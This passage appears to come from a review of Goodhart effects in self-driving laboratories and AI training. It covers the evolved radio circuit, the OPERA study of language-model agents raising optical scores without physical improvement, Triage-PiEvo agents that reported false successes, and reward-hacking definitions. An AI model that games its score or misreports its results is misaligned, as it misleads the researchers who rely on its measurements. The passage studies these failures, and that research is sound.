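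Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a case in which the score was wrong from the start. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal, at 25 kilohertz. The parts were ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Rewarding only oscillation had failed in early trials, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was noise. Above 60 hertz, the score was

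$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

where a is the amplitude, f the average frequency, k a constant, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak, fluctuating signal of 10 to 50 millivolts. These circuits had apparently become radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and the signals happened to stay steady during the 2-millisecond test. The circuit board's tracks served as the antenna and were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When a person held a hand near many of the non-oscillating circuits, their output voltage rose.

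Radio noise was present in the room before the experiment began, but no circuit could pick it up usefully until selection had assembled an antenna and an amplifier. Selection therefore did more than enrich an artifact that some candidates already had, but the genetic algorithm was not seeking one out. It made random changes and kept what scored well, and it could not represent a radio, a computer or the difference between receiving a signal and generating one.

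The measuring equipment could become part of the circuit. Bird and Layzell write that circuits in earlier experiments came to use the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the output frequency by as much as 30%.

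### Language-model agents at an optical bench

The evolved circuits are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often such things happened per attempt. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for language-model agents that ran three kinds of optical experiment. In beam shaping, the agent adjusts a phase mask, which delays different parts of a laser beam by different amounts, so that a lens focuses the beam into a desired arrangement of light. In structured-light reconstruction, a projector casts patterns on an object and software works out the object's shape from how the patterns appear to a camera. In interferometry, two overlapping beams form fringes, from which software calculates the phase of the light.

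At each step the agent chose an action, such as changing the mask or projecting another pattern. It could pick from a fixed set, combine actions or write a new procedure. It always received a performance score, L₂. In half of the conditions it also received residuals, L₁, which are separate numbers that each measure how far the experiment is from meeting one physical condition. L₁ and L₂ both came from data available during the experiment. L₃ compared the result with the true shape, phase map or target pattern. The agent never saw L₃, so this withheld measurement is an independent test of the true objective.

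The team counted a decision as a score increase without physical improvement if

$$\Delta L_2 > \tau_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta L_3 \le \tau_3$$

where τ₂ and τ₃ are tolerances that allow for measurement scatter. The agents worked on 90 problems and made 7,486 valid decisions. Three models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek v4 pro and Qwen 3.7 max, went through the full design, and Claude Opus 4.7 through part of it. The team also varied the instruction.

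| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action within the budget | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put an immediate increase in the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The difference held for every model, for all 25 combinations of stricter and looser tolerances, and for GPT-5.1 with its reasoning mode on or off.

In beam shaping, a phase mask redirects light without absorbing it, so light that misses the target lands elsewhere. Suppose the goal is four equally bright spots and the score measures only how evenly the light is divided among them. One mask puts 90% of the light into the spots, in shares of 27%, 24%, 21% and 18%. A second mask puts 15% into each spot and scatters the remaining 40% around them. The second mask gets a perfect score but delivers a third less light to the spots. The study's score was less crude, but it also did not fully account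 for light outside the target, so it could rise as light moved there. One of the residuals measured that stray light directly.

In structured-light reconstruction, the score could rise because the measurements seemed to cover more of the object, even though the number of valid depth readings had not increased. Such misleading increases were less common in interferometry, where a better fit to the fringes usually came with a better phase map.

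Optimizing a score can lead an agent away from the physically best action. For some recorded decisions, the team copied the simulator's state and tried the chosen action and five alternatives. In structured-light reconstruction, agents with only the score picked the physically best of the six actions 2% of the time, compared with 17% expected from random choice. Agents given residuals picked it 34% of the time. The check covered only three blocks of problems in this task, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an agent that does worse than chance is probably following a score that favors worse actions.

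Part of the improvement came from having more information. Giving the agents one extra number that combined all the residuals cut the event rate from 39.5% to 11.6%, and giving them the full list cut it to 2.3%. Naming the residuals and explaining what they meant also helped the agents use less of their budget. On 270 further problems, agents with residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies.

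The percentages in the main result are shares of all decisions, so an agent could lower its event rate just by raising the score less often. The higher success rate of the agents with residuals makes it unlikely that this alone explains their lower event rate.

However, a decision counts toward these percentages if physical performance stays the same, so many of the counted decisions may be harmless steps that take a little time. The percentages therefore don't measure how often decisions do damage. They also don't measure how many experiments ended badly, since an agent can raise the score without physical improvement at one step and make a real improvement at the next.

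Xu and colleagues also made all these decisions in simulators. They later moved selected protocols to real instruments, but they froze the protocols first and did not feed hardware measurements back to the agents. In the structured-light system, the transferred protocol used 60.0% of the projection budget on average, compared with 95.8% for a standard method. In the beam-shaping test, the laser spots were somewhat wider than in the simulator, at 0.67 instead of 0.59 times the theoretical limit, with a target of 0.50. These tests are good evidence that the protocols work on real equipment, but they don't measure how often an agent on real equipment would raise its score without a physical improvement.

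The language model was also not essential. A fixed rule that used the same residuals needed 0.8% less of the total budget than the agents under familiar conditions and 2.5% more under changed ones. Constrained Bayesian optimization, which takes physical requirements into account when it picks an experiment, used about as much of the budget as the agents under familiar conditions and 2.6% more under changed ones. The agents also finished with slightly lower physical performance than the stronger conventional methods. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the right things, and much less from the method used to interpret the measurements.

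Choosing the right residuals was easier here than it would be in a new field, because the designers knew which physical conditions the score left out and chose residuals to cover them. A catalyst team that does not suspect platinum contamination would not think to add a residual for it.

The rate of empty gains rose from 23.6% to 39.0% when the instruction put the score first, so the agents did respond to being told to pursue it. But with only the score to go on, they had little means of telling an empty gain from a real one. When they could use the residuals to tell the difference, the rate was 1.9%, even under the instruction to put the score first. We would expect this if the agents had been misled, and it is fairly good evidence against a strong preference for the score as such. A model whose training had rewarded it for exploiting scores might behave differently with the same residuals.

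### Rewards for microscopes

Researchers in automated microscopy have published fewer quantitative results on this problem but have been concerned about it for longer. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish an experiment's objective from its reward. The objective might be a more stable solar material, and whether an experiment helped may become clear only years later. The reward is something the software can calculate during the session or at its end, such as image resolution. They warned that automated experiments could suffer from reward hacking, which they defined as pursuing a reward that is nominally correct but does not match the objective. They proposed that, for the next several years, software should make the fast decisions while a person watches the experiment and adjusts its course.

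The warning was hypothetical and came without an example from a real microscope, but there is plenty of opportunity for the problem to occur. In *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy*, Barakati, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that all earlier work on automating microscopes relied on rewards, explicitly or not, including image contrast and noise level. Both are easy to improve in unhelpful ways, since blurring an image reduces noise and overexposing it can produce strong contrast.

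Barakati and colleagues propose combining several competing rewards. To tune a program that finds atoms in an image, they reward it for finding about the expected number and penalize it for marking atoms closer together than the crystal lattice allows. A program could reach the expected number by marking specks of noise, but many of those would be in impossible positions. The combined reward can still mislead when a crystal is missing atoms, because the correct count should then be lower than expected. In another example, they look for damaged regions in a crystal and reward compact regions with short boundaries. This is sensible if damage occurs in compact patches, but it could favor results that omit scattered damage.

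By 2026 the work had moved on to testing rewards. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, studied a controller that divides its time between taking images, which show the specimen's structure, and measuring spectra, which reveal the property of interest. One of its tasks was to learn to predict the spectrum from the image across the whole specimen. The natural reward would be a fall in prediction error, but nobody can calculate that error during an experiment, because it depends on spectra that the microscope has not measured yet. The controller was therefore rewarded for becoming more confident:

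$$r_t = \omega(N_t)\,\bigl[U_t - U_{t+1}\bigr], \qquad \omega(N) = \frac{N}{N+N_0}$$

U is the model's average uncertainty over a panel of 32 images, scaled to a fixed unit. The weight ω grows with N, the number of spectra measured so far, and reaches one half at N₀, so early changes in U count for less. The panel stays the same because removing difficult images could lower U by itself. The reward can also be negative, which penalizes the controller when a new spectrum raises U.

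These precautions did not make confidence a good proxy. Kalinin compared it with the true prediction error, which the controller never saw. For two of the three types of model, step-by-step changes in uncertainty were only weakly related to changes in error. For the third, a neural network whose uncertainty was estimated by randomly switching off parts of it, the relationship was negative, so the network could grow more confident while its predictions got worse. Measuring where a model is unsure may still help over a longer period, which a step-by-step comparison would miss.

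The other task was to find the strongest spectral signal, with a reward for each new record. The reward is based on a measurement, which on a real instrument also depends on the detector's gain, the beam current, the exposure time and the background subtraction. If the beam current drifts upward during a session, the same material produces a stronger signal and the controller receives a reward. Random noise can also produce false records. The study used stored data from one specimen and added no noise to the spectra, so neither problem could arise. For live use, Kalinin asks that the calibration state, processing steps and raw spectrum be available along with the reward.

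### Rare, or rarely checked

There are few documented cases of a physical closed loop exploiting its own measurement. One is the evolved radio. The best example from a recent self-driving laboratory is probably the manganese oxides whose stability score improved as they dissolved, although the optimizer did not create those misleading scores. There seems to be no well-documented case of a laboratory agent knowingly pursuing a false reading.

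There are good reasons to think such exploitation really is uncommon. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 circuits, each described by 1,800 bits, while the carbon nanotube campaign ran about 100 experiments with four settings. An optimizer that controls only four furnace settings can't build an antenna, and 100 experiments give it few chances to find a rare flaw. Many loops also have physical limits that rule out the strangest recipes.

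That protection weakens as laboratories give software more freedom. In the optical study, the agents could write their own procedures, and 53 of 60 attempts produced a procedure that ran. Independent tests rejected 11 of those 53. Running without errors was therefore weak evidence that a procedure did its job, and a laboratory without the independent tests would have had little other evidence.

The other explanation is that few people look for artifacts. Bird and Layzell discovered the radio because they examined high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, and the manganese problem was found because negative scores seemed odd enough to investigate. An artifact that produced plausible scores would have given no reason to investigate. Volk and Abolhasani found that even basic data on precision are often missing.

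Researchers may also notice such a problem, fix it and never publish it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) notes that most stories of evolutionary algorithms surprising their makers had spread only by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says much the same of machine learning in general, and 16 of the 26 anecdotes it collects had not been documented before. Collections like these show that surprising behavior occurs, but not how often, because nobody knows how many uneventful experiments were run.

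Estimating the rate of exploitation would require a fair number of campaigns that were independently checked regardless of their scores. If checks on ten such campaigns found no exploitation, a true rate of 26% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. With a hundred clean campaigns, the corresponding rate would be about 3%.

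## Choosing, combining and checking measurements

Laboratories rely on quick proxies because independent checks are slow, and measuring a thousand candidates roughly can turn up a better one than measuring ten perfectly.

### What a cheap test is worth

Suppose the proxy and the true objective are jointly normal with correlation r. A team tests n candidates and keeps the one with the best proxy. On average, its true value exceeds that of a typical candidate by

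$$G = r \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)\big]$$

standard deviations, where Z₁ to Zₙ are independent standard normal draws. A direct test of the true objective has r = 1.

| Tests | r | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 direct | 1 | 1.54 |
| 30 direct | 1 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 cheap | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 cheap | 0.7 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 cheap | 0.6 | 2.31 |

With r = 0.6, a thousand proxy tests achieve about as much as 24 direct ones, so they are the better choice if a direct test takes more than about 42 times as long. In the Lila search, the 1,000-hour run took 6,000 times as long as the ten-minute screen. With that difference, proxy tests would be the better choice even at r = 0.4, where a thousand of them match only six or seven direct tests.

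Raising r from 0.6 to 0.7 helps nearly as much here as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that drug companies have underrated the benefit of a higher correlation. Their model makes the same normal assumption but calculates what share of the candidates that pass a screen are real successes, when successes are rare. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 increases that share more than testing ten times as many candidates does. When the correlation is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps.

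They suggest that a gradual loss of good disease models helps explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far cheaper. Their model makes this plausible, since a small loss of correlation can cancel a large gain in speed. It can't establish that the loss happened, because companies rarely measure these correlations.

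The formula for G also assumes that the correlation r is the same across all candidates. A team usually estimates r from an early batch, where r can be high just because the proxy separates poor candidates from decent ones, so the team has to recheck the correlation among the best candidates.

Among the candidates that score highest on the proxy, the average true value is a more informative check than the correlation between proxy and true value. Even if the normal model is exactly right, an overall correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.23 among the top 1% by proxy, so a low correlation there doesn't prove that the proxy has stopped working. With the same overall correlation, the ten best of 1,000 candidates by proxy should have an average true value about 1.6 standard deviations above that of the typical candidate. Testing those ten directly would measure that average with a standard error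 of about 0.26 standard deviations. An average of only 0.5 would be strong evidence that the proxy had stopped working at the top, but it wouldn't show why.

### Combining several properties

The simplest way to combine several properties is a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues report that the early algorithms in Alexei Lapkin's group reduced objectives such as yield and cost to one number, and that the group later moved to multi-objective Bayesian optimization.

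A weighted sum can reject a good compromise whatever the weights. Suppose catalyst A scores 1 for activity and 0 for durability, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. If activity has weight w and durability 1 − w, then A's total is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so C never wins, even though it is the only one of the three with both activity and durability.

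This happens because C lies behind the straight line that joins A and B, and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge. *Chimera* (Häse, Roch and Aspuru-Guzik, 2018) lists this among the drawbacks of weighted sums and discusses two alternatives. One is to maximize a single property while keeping the others above set limits. If durability must be at least 0.4, the most active catalyst that qualifies is C. If the limit is 0.5, only B qualifies, and it has no catalytic activity. Setting a sensible limit requires knowing what is achievable, and a team starting a search often doesn't know that.

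The other alternative is to rank the objectives. Chimera, a method proposed by Häse and colleagues, takes a ranking and a tolerance for each objective. The tolerance is how far the objective may fall short of its best value, as a share of the range seen so far. With activity ranked first and a tolerance of 60%, any catalyst with an activity of at least 0.4 is acceptable. Both A and C qualify, and Chimera selects C because it is more durable. With a tolerance of 50%, only A is acceptable. Chimera turns the ranking into a single score that an ordinary optimizer can use, and updates the score after every experiment.

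Häse's team tested Chimera on a simulated HPLC robot, built from 1,500 real experiments. The goals, in order of importance, were a strong signal, low sample use and a short run time. In one test, the team set limits of 2,000 counts, 7.5 microliters and 54 seconds, which no setting could meet together. Chimera reached an acceptable signal and sample volume but exceeded the time limit, as the ranking required. A constraint-based method took longer to reduce the sample volume. Chimera's behavior is sensible if the ranking is right, but a team that ranked activity above durability would sacrifice durability when it couldn't meet both limits.

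Pareto search puts off the choice and measures progress by hypervolume, the region of outcomes that at least one candidate equals or beats, counted from a reference point q:

$$\mathrm{HV}(P) = \mathrm{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{p \in P} [q, p]\Big)$$

P is the set of results so far, and [q, p] is the box with corners at q and p. The usual rule, expected hypervolume improvement, picks the experiment expected to enlarge this region most. With the reference point q at −0.1 for both properties, catalysts A and B cover an area of 0.21 and C adds another 0.20, so C scores highly. With q at zero, A and B cover no area, so the choice of reference point matters a lot. Units matter less than in the sartan search, because switching from dollars to cents multiplies every volume by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

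A Pareto front keeps the best measured trade-offs, so readings that look good by chance tend to end up on it. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a noise-aware version of the rule that treats the front as uncertain. Laboratories already use Pareto methods for a range of problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions Fast-Cat, which mapped fronts for catalysts, and flow reactors that jointly optimized yield, process intensification and scale-up.

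The drawback is that some experiments go to parts of the front that nobody wants. Häse and colleagues argue that a search needs fewer experiments if people state their preferences at the start. Somebody also has to choose from the front at the end, and it can have many members. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a campaign in which an AI agent tuned the electronic properties of phosphine ligands, molecules that attach to a metal catalyst. The front grew from 3 members to 17 over 48 evaluations. One of the objectives turned out to have almost no effect, and the count of heavy atoms kept the molecules small on its own, so adding objectives does not necessarily add information.

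None of these methods can account for a property that nobody measures. If two catalysts differ only in how fast they poison a membrane, and no instrument in the loop detects this, the optimizer cannot distinguish them. A bad measurement is no better than a missing one, as when a bad stability score put the manganese oxides on Jenewein's Pareto front.

Controlled comparisons between narrow and broad objectives are hard to find. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a computational one. Its system, SAGA, designs molecules and lets language-model agents add objectives between rounds of the search. The task was to find antibiotics against *E. coli*, starting with objectives for predicted potency, low toxicity and novelty. The version with fixed objectives raised predicted activity, but its molecules scored significantly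 lower on drug-likeness than SAGA's.

The fixed version already had more than one objective, so this compares a few objectives with a larger set. SAGA had also added its own drug-likeness filter, which makes its lead on drug-likeness less surprising. For physical experiments, Bai's activity-guided and stability-guided rounds are still the closest thing to a comparison, despite the flaws already described.

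### Measuring the winners again

Repeating a measurement is the usual remedy for the regressional form of the Goodhart effect, in which the winner's score is partly due to luck. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the winner's reading averaged 3.55 and its true value 1.77. A second reading would also average 1.77. To get an unbiased estimate, the team has to use only the second reading. Averaging the two, as many people would, gives 2.66 and keeps half of the bias.

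Some laboratories repeat every test. *A self-driving lab for solution-processed electrochromic thin films* (2025) describes making each of 100 recipes twice in a search over coatings that change color with voltage. The same effort could have covered 200 recipes once each. Under the normal model, if the noise is as large as the real differences between recipes, duplicates give a higher average gain than single tests, 2.05 compared with 1.94. If the noise is half as large, single tests give the higher gain, 2.46 compared with 2.36. Repeating only the best few results takes much less effort than either. Duplicates from one batch also share any error that affected the whole batch.

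*Batched Bayesian Optimization for Drug Design in Noisy Environments* (Bellamy, Abdel Rehim and colleagues, 2022) tested a more selective policy on 288 sets of drug-activity data with added noise. The program retested a compound if the model predicted that it was active but the assay had found it inactive. Each retest replaced a test of a new compound. The policy found more truly active compounds when the data were noisy, and the improvement was clearer in longer searches. It gave no benefit without added noise.

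This is good evidence that retests can be worth the extra measurements, but the policy only catches good compounds with unlucky readings. The mistake that matters here is accepting a poor compound because of a lucky reading, and the policy never retests those compounds. To catch them, a laboratory would retest compounds that measured much better than the model predicted.

Another remedy, which needs no extra experiments, is to choose the tested recipe with the best predicted mean instead of the one with the best single reading. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, simulated noisy processes and found that the best single reading was often a favorable outlier. Choosing by predicted mean consistently gave better results because the model also takes neighboring recipes into account. The gain depends on the model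 and was largest for the one that represented the process most accurately.

Volk and Abolhasani warn that repeating one recipe several times in a row can give a biased estimate of precision. They recommend running a random recipe before each repeat, so that residue from the previous recipe can affect the result as it would in a real search. They also warn that high throughput often can't make up for imprecise experiments.

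Repeats do nothing about errors that recur every time, such as an overlapping by-product in a chromatography peak.

### A second instrument

A second instrument that relies on different physics can catch errors of that kind. If one reading in a thousand from each instrument has a large artifact, and the artifacts are independent, both will be wrong about the same sample once in a million. A second instrument helps most against rare large errors, but it also helps against causal Goodhart effects, where a recipe can change one instrument's reading without changing the material.

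Everything depends on the errors being independent. Two optical assays that a colored compound fools in the same way amount to little more than one assay. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even lower the share of real successes among the candidates that pass, if it agrees closely with the first test but only weakly with the goal. In the normal model, call the first test X, the second Y and the goal U. For two candidates with the same X, the one with the higher Y is on average the worse one whenever

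$$\rho_{YU} < \rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XU}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. If the tests correlate at 0.8 and the first correlates with the goal at 0.5, the second needs a correlation above 0.4 to be any use. Below that, the agreement between the tests comes mostly from shared errors, so a high Y suggests that X was too high. Laboratories often validate a new assay by showing that it agrees with an old one, and this is the wrong thing to ask of a second opinion.

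*Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory built around this idea. Robots carried samples to a mass spectrometer and to a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which gives information about how a molecule's atoms are connected. In the screening steps, a reaction had to pass both tests. The reactions for five of six target compounds passed, and all five worked again on a larger scale.

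In the final step, the NMR spectra were too crowded for the software to interpret, so it assessed the products using only mass spectrometry and chromatography. One product had closed into an unexpected ring. It had the same mass as the intended compound, and the software could not have distinguished them with the data it was using. Chemists noticed the problem in the NMR spectrum, which the robots had still recorded, and X-ray crystallography confirmed it. One case is little evidence of how often such errors occur, but it clearly illustrates the risk of assessing products without NMR, because the error got through at the only step where the software did not use it.

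Requiring two passes also discards good candidates. Some compounds give a clear NMR spectrum but no mass signal. If each instrument independently rejects 10% of the good reactions, the pair rejects 19%. If the two results are kept separate instead of added into one score, researchers can at least see which test a candidate failed. Xu and colleagues also found that separate checks helped their optical agents more than one combined number did.

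### From fast tests to slow ones

Staged testing reserves the slow, direct measurement for the most promising candidates. Suppose a team runs 1,000 cheap tests with r = 0.6, tests the ten best candidates directly and keeps the best of those. Under the normal model, the average gain is about 2.85, compared with 1.94 for the cheap tests alone. If the 1,000 cheap tests cost as much as 30 direct ones, the team could instead run 40 direct tests on the same budget, but the average gain would be only 2.16.

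The method also limits the damage from the extremal form. If the proxy stopped being informative among the highest-scoring candidates, the ten finalists would be no better than ten random candidates, but the best of them would still average 1.54. If the relation reversed there, the finalists would be worse than random, and including a few randomly chosen candidates among them would help protect against this.

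Adding more screening stages does not make up for weak tests. Scannell and Bosley modeled stages that each pass the candidates scoring in the top tenth of all candidates on that stage's test. They counted a candidate as a success if it was in the top tenth on the goal. With one test that correlates at 0.9 with the goal, a company screens 14 candidates for each success it finds. With three tests that correlate at 0.6 with the goal and with each other, it screens 70, and a smaller share of the candidates that pass are successes.

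In a traditional funnel, late results never correct the first test. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization fits one model to the cheap and expensive results together and chooses both the next candidate and the test to run on it. McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, used it in a physical search for compounds that block histone deacetylase, an enzyme that affects gene activity and is a target for cancer drugs. There were three tests, with costs set mainly by how long they take:

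| Test | Relative cost | Chosen in round 1 | Chosen in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking on a computer | 0.01 | 3,385 | 380 |
| Inhibition at one concentration | 0.2 | 261 | 336 |
| Full dose–response curve | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The platform could not make every compound the algorithm selected. It succeeded in 40 of 79 attempted syntheses in the first round and 70 of 106 in the second. In the second round, the algorithm selected the compound with the best docking score from the first, but this compound inhibited the enzyme by only 11%. Several related compounds that had also docked well performed poorly too, so a laboratory that relied on docking alone would have overrated the whole family. After a month, the team had several new inhibitors that worked at concentrations below one micromolar, though none was as potent as the natural product used for comparison.

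The correlation between the tests was only 0.38, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.14. This is too weak by the standard in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, where Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) recommend a cheap source only if it has an R² above 0.8 and costs less than about a tenth as much as the expensive one. In one of their benchmarks, a cheap calculation of how easily molecules polarize saved a good part of the budget. When they lowered its R² to 0.49 and raised its cost to half that of the expensive test, one version of the algorithm did worse than it did without the cheap source.

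The two results conflict less than they seem to, because docking cost a hundredth as much as the best test and McDonald's model could learn which kinds of molecule docking predicts well. In tests on stored data, the method did best with varied molecules and weak to moderate correlations. A plain funnel did better when the correlation was strong, and using only the expensive test did best when there was almost no correlation. The thresholds of Sabanza-Gil and colleagues are therefore a cautious starting point. The physical campaign can't show whether docking helped, because the team did not run a second search without it.

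Torresi and Friederich are more optimistic about weak proxies. Their method measures a sample partway through a process, such as after one layer of a solar cell, and then decides whether to finish it or start another. It beat standard Bayesian optimization in all their simulated two-stage problems and in a three-stage problem where half of each intermediate state was hidden. But the final result in these simulations always depends on the state that the early measurement describes, whereas a docking score has no guaranteed connection to a drug's effect. The simulations also treat the last measurement as the goal, so they can't show what happens when that measurement is misleading too.

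### Results the optimizer never sees

If the result of a slow test goes back into the loop, the test becomes part of what the loop optimizes. Withholding a measurement from the loop avoids this, so the measurement can show whether the search is still making progress. It can reveal any form of the Goodhart effect because it directly measures the gap between proxy and goal, but it doesn't prevent the effect. It is also the natural defense against the adversarial form, since a supplier who doesn't know about a test can't prepare powders for it.

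*Triage-PiEvo* (2026) describes a simulated discovery task with a deliberate flaw, in which raising one physically meaningless quantity pushes the proxy above 0.90 while the true score stays below 0.40. Agents had 24 rounds. Those that did not filter the evidence they accepted took in between 5.3 and 6 false successes per run and reported high scores, but did badly on the withheld test. Their own reports gave no hint of the problem. Because the designers built in the flaw, the experiment cannot show how common such flaws are in real laboratories.

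The main drawback of checking is that it uses slow tests that could otherwise guide the search. A sample of ten winners and ten random candidates would often be large enough to reveal a serious failure but too small to catch a rare one. Withheld results also stop being independent if people use them to make selections. If a team runs ten campaigns and publishes the one with the best withheld result, luck tends to inflate that result, just as it inflates the winning candidate's score within a campaign.

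### When to stop and when to change the objective

Stopping early limits search pressure, so it helps against the extremal form and rare large errors. Its effect on true value depends on how the errors are distributed, which the team usually doesn't know. Stopping at 100 candidates instead of 1,000 lowers the winner's true value by about half a standard deviation in the earlier example with normal errors, but nearly doubles it in the example with rare artifacts.

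The agent in *La Agente Óptima* proposed stopping when the hypervolume grew by less than about 1% and no new ligand came near the target region. It had noticed that progress was slowing, and the later batches did contribute only about 7% of the hypervolume. This rule saves money but doesn't protect against a Goodhart effect, because it depends only on the measured properties. If an artifact suddenly raised the score, the rule would favor continuing. A safer rule is to test the leading candidates directly at intervals and stop when their true value no longer rises.

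People can also change the objective partway through. This addresses the extremal and causal forms of Goodhart's law if somebody notices that the top-scoring candidates have something odd in common. It can also correct an objective that was wrong from the start, such as one for dye recipes that ignores cost. Chemists already do this informally. Häse and colleagues note that a combined score sometimes needs refining after the first runs because it did not produce the balance people wanted.

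SAGA makes the review a regular step, with three levels of human involvement. When scientists took part in both the analysis and the planning, they pointed out that the molecules were hard to make, and the system adjusted its objectives. With no human involvement, the software detected that predicted activity rose as drug-likeness fell, and that the top molecules contained too many groups the body breaks down quickly. It then added a score for metabolic stability, which experts later judged correct. All three versions produced a better balance of predicted properties than the fixed objectives did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a review at all.

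The laboratory results are more modest. Du and colleagues made 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per milliliter when combined with a second substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to cross. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. That is a reasonable first hit for an antibiotic project, but it is not evidence that revising the objectives improved the real compounds, because there was no matching set of molecules from the fixed objectives.

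A review takes up experts' time and can also bias the objective. People who can change the objective after seeing the results may keep changing it until it favors the candidates they already like, much as Takle's team chose its weights. A team can guard against this by choosing the withheld measurement before the campaign begins and keeping it the same when the objective changes.

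## Reward hacking in AI training

AI training can search for better model parameters much as an automated laboratory searches for a better recipe, with a reward in place of a laboratory measurement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

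Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The algorithm receives no information about the task beyond these scores. If the reward depends on how little clutter is visible, the robot earns as much for hiding things in the wrong cabinets as for putting them away properly, and the algorithm reinforces either behavior.

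### Where the reward comes from

People can't rate every attempt, so developers often show them pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives to responses A and B. If r_A is 1 higher than r_B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of new responses without further human work.

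Developers can also replace the human raters with an AI judge or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with the correct one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the weaknesses of each source of reward. Reward models trained on human ratings tend to give higher scores to answers that are long, flattering or authoritative in tone. An AI judge passes its own biases on to the model being trained. Automatic checks are more objective but narrow. If a check looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning can receive the same reward as a sound derivation.

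### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

J is the expected total reward, and π and π′ are the two policies. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, which means that raising it can never lower the true reward.

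Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. It can score two policies differently when the owner values them equally, or equally when the owner prefers one, but it never scores the worse policy higher.

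This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, with a probability of 60%, while another cleans the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleans the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives the first policy a higher score, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

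The definition is strict because a single reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and proposes another, based on a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the reference policy's behavior, which excludes rewards that were bad from the start. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. By this definition, a model that exploits flaws in its reward but still improves on the true reward has not hacked it.

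### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how a proxy can help at first and do harm later. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this can lower the true reward.

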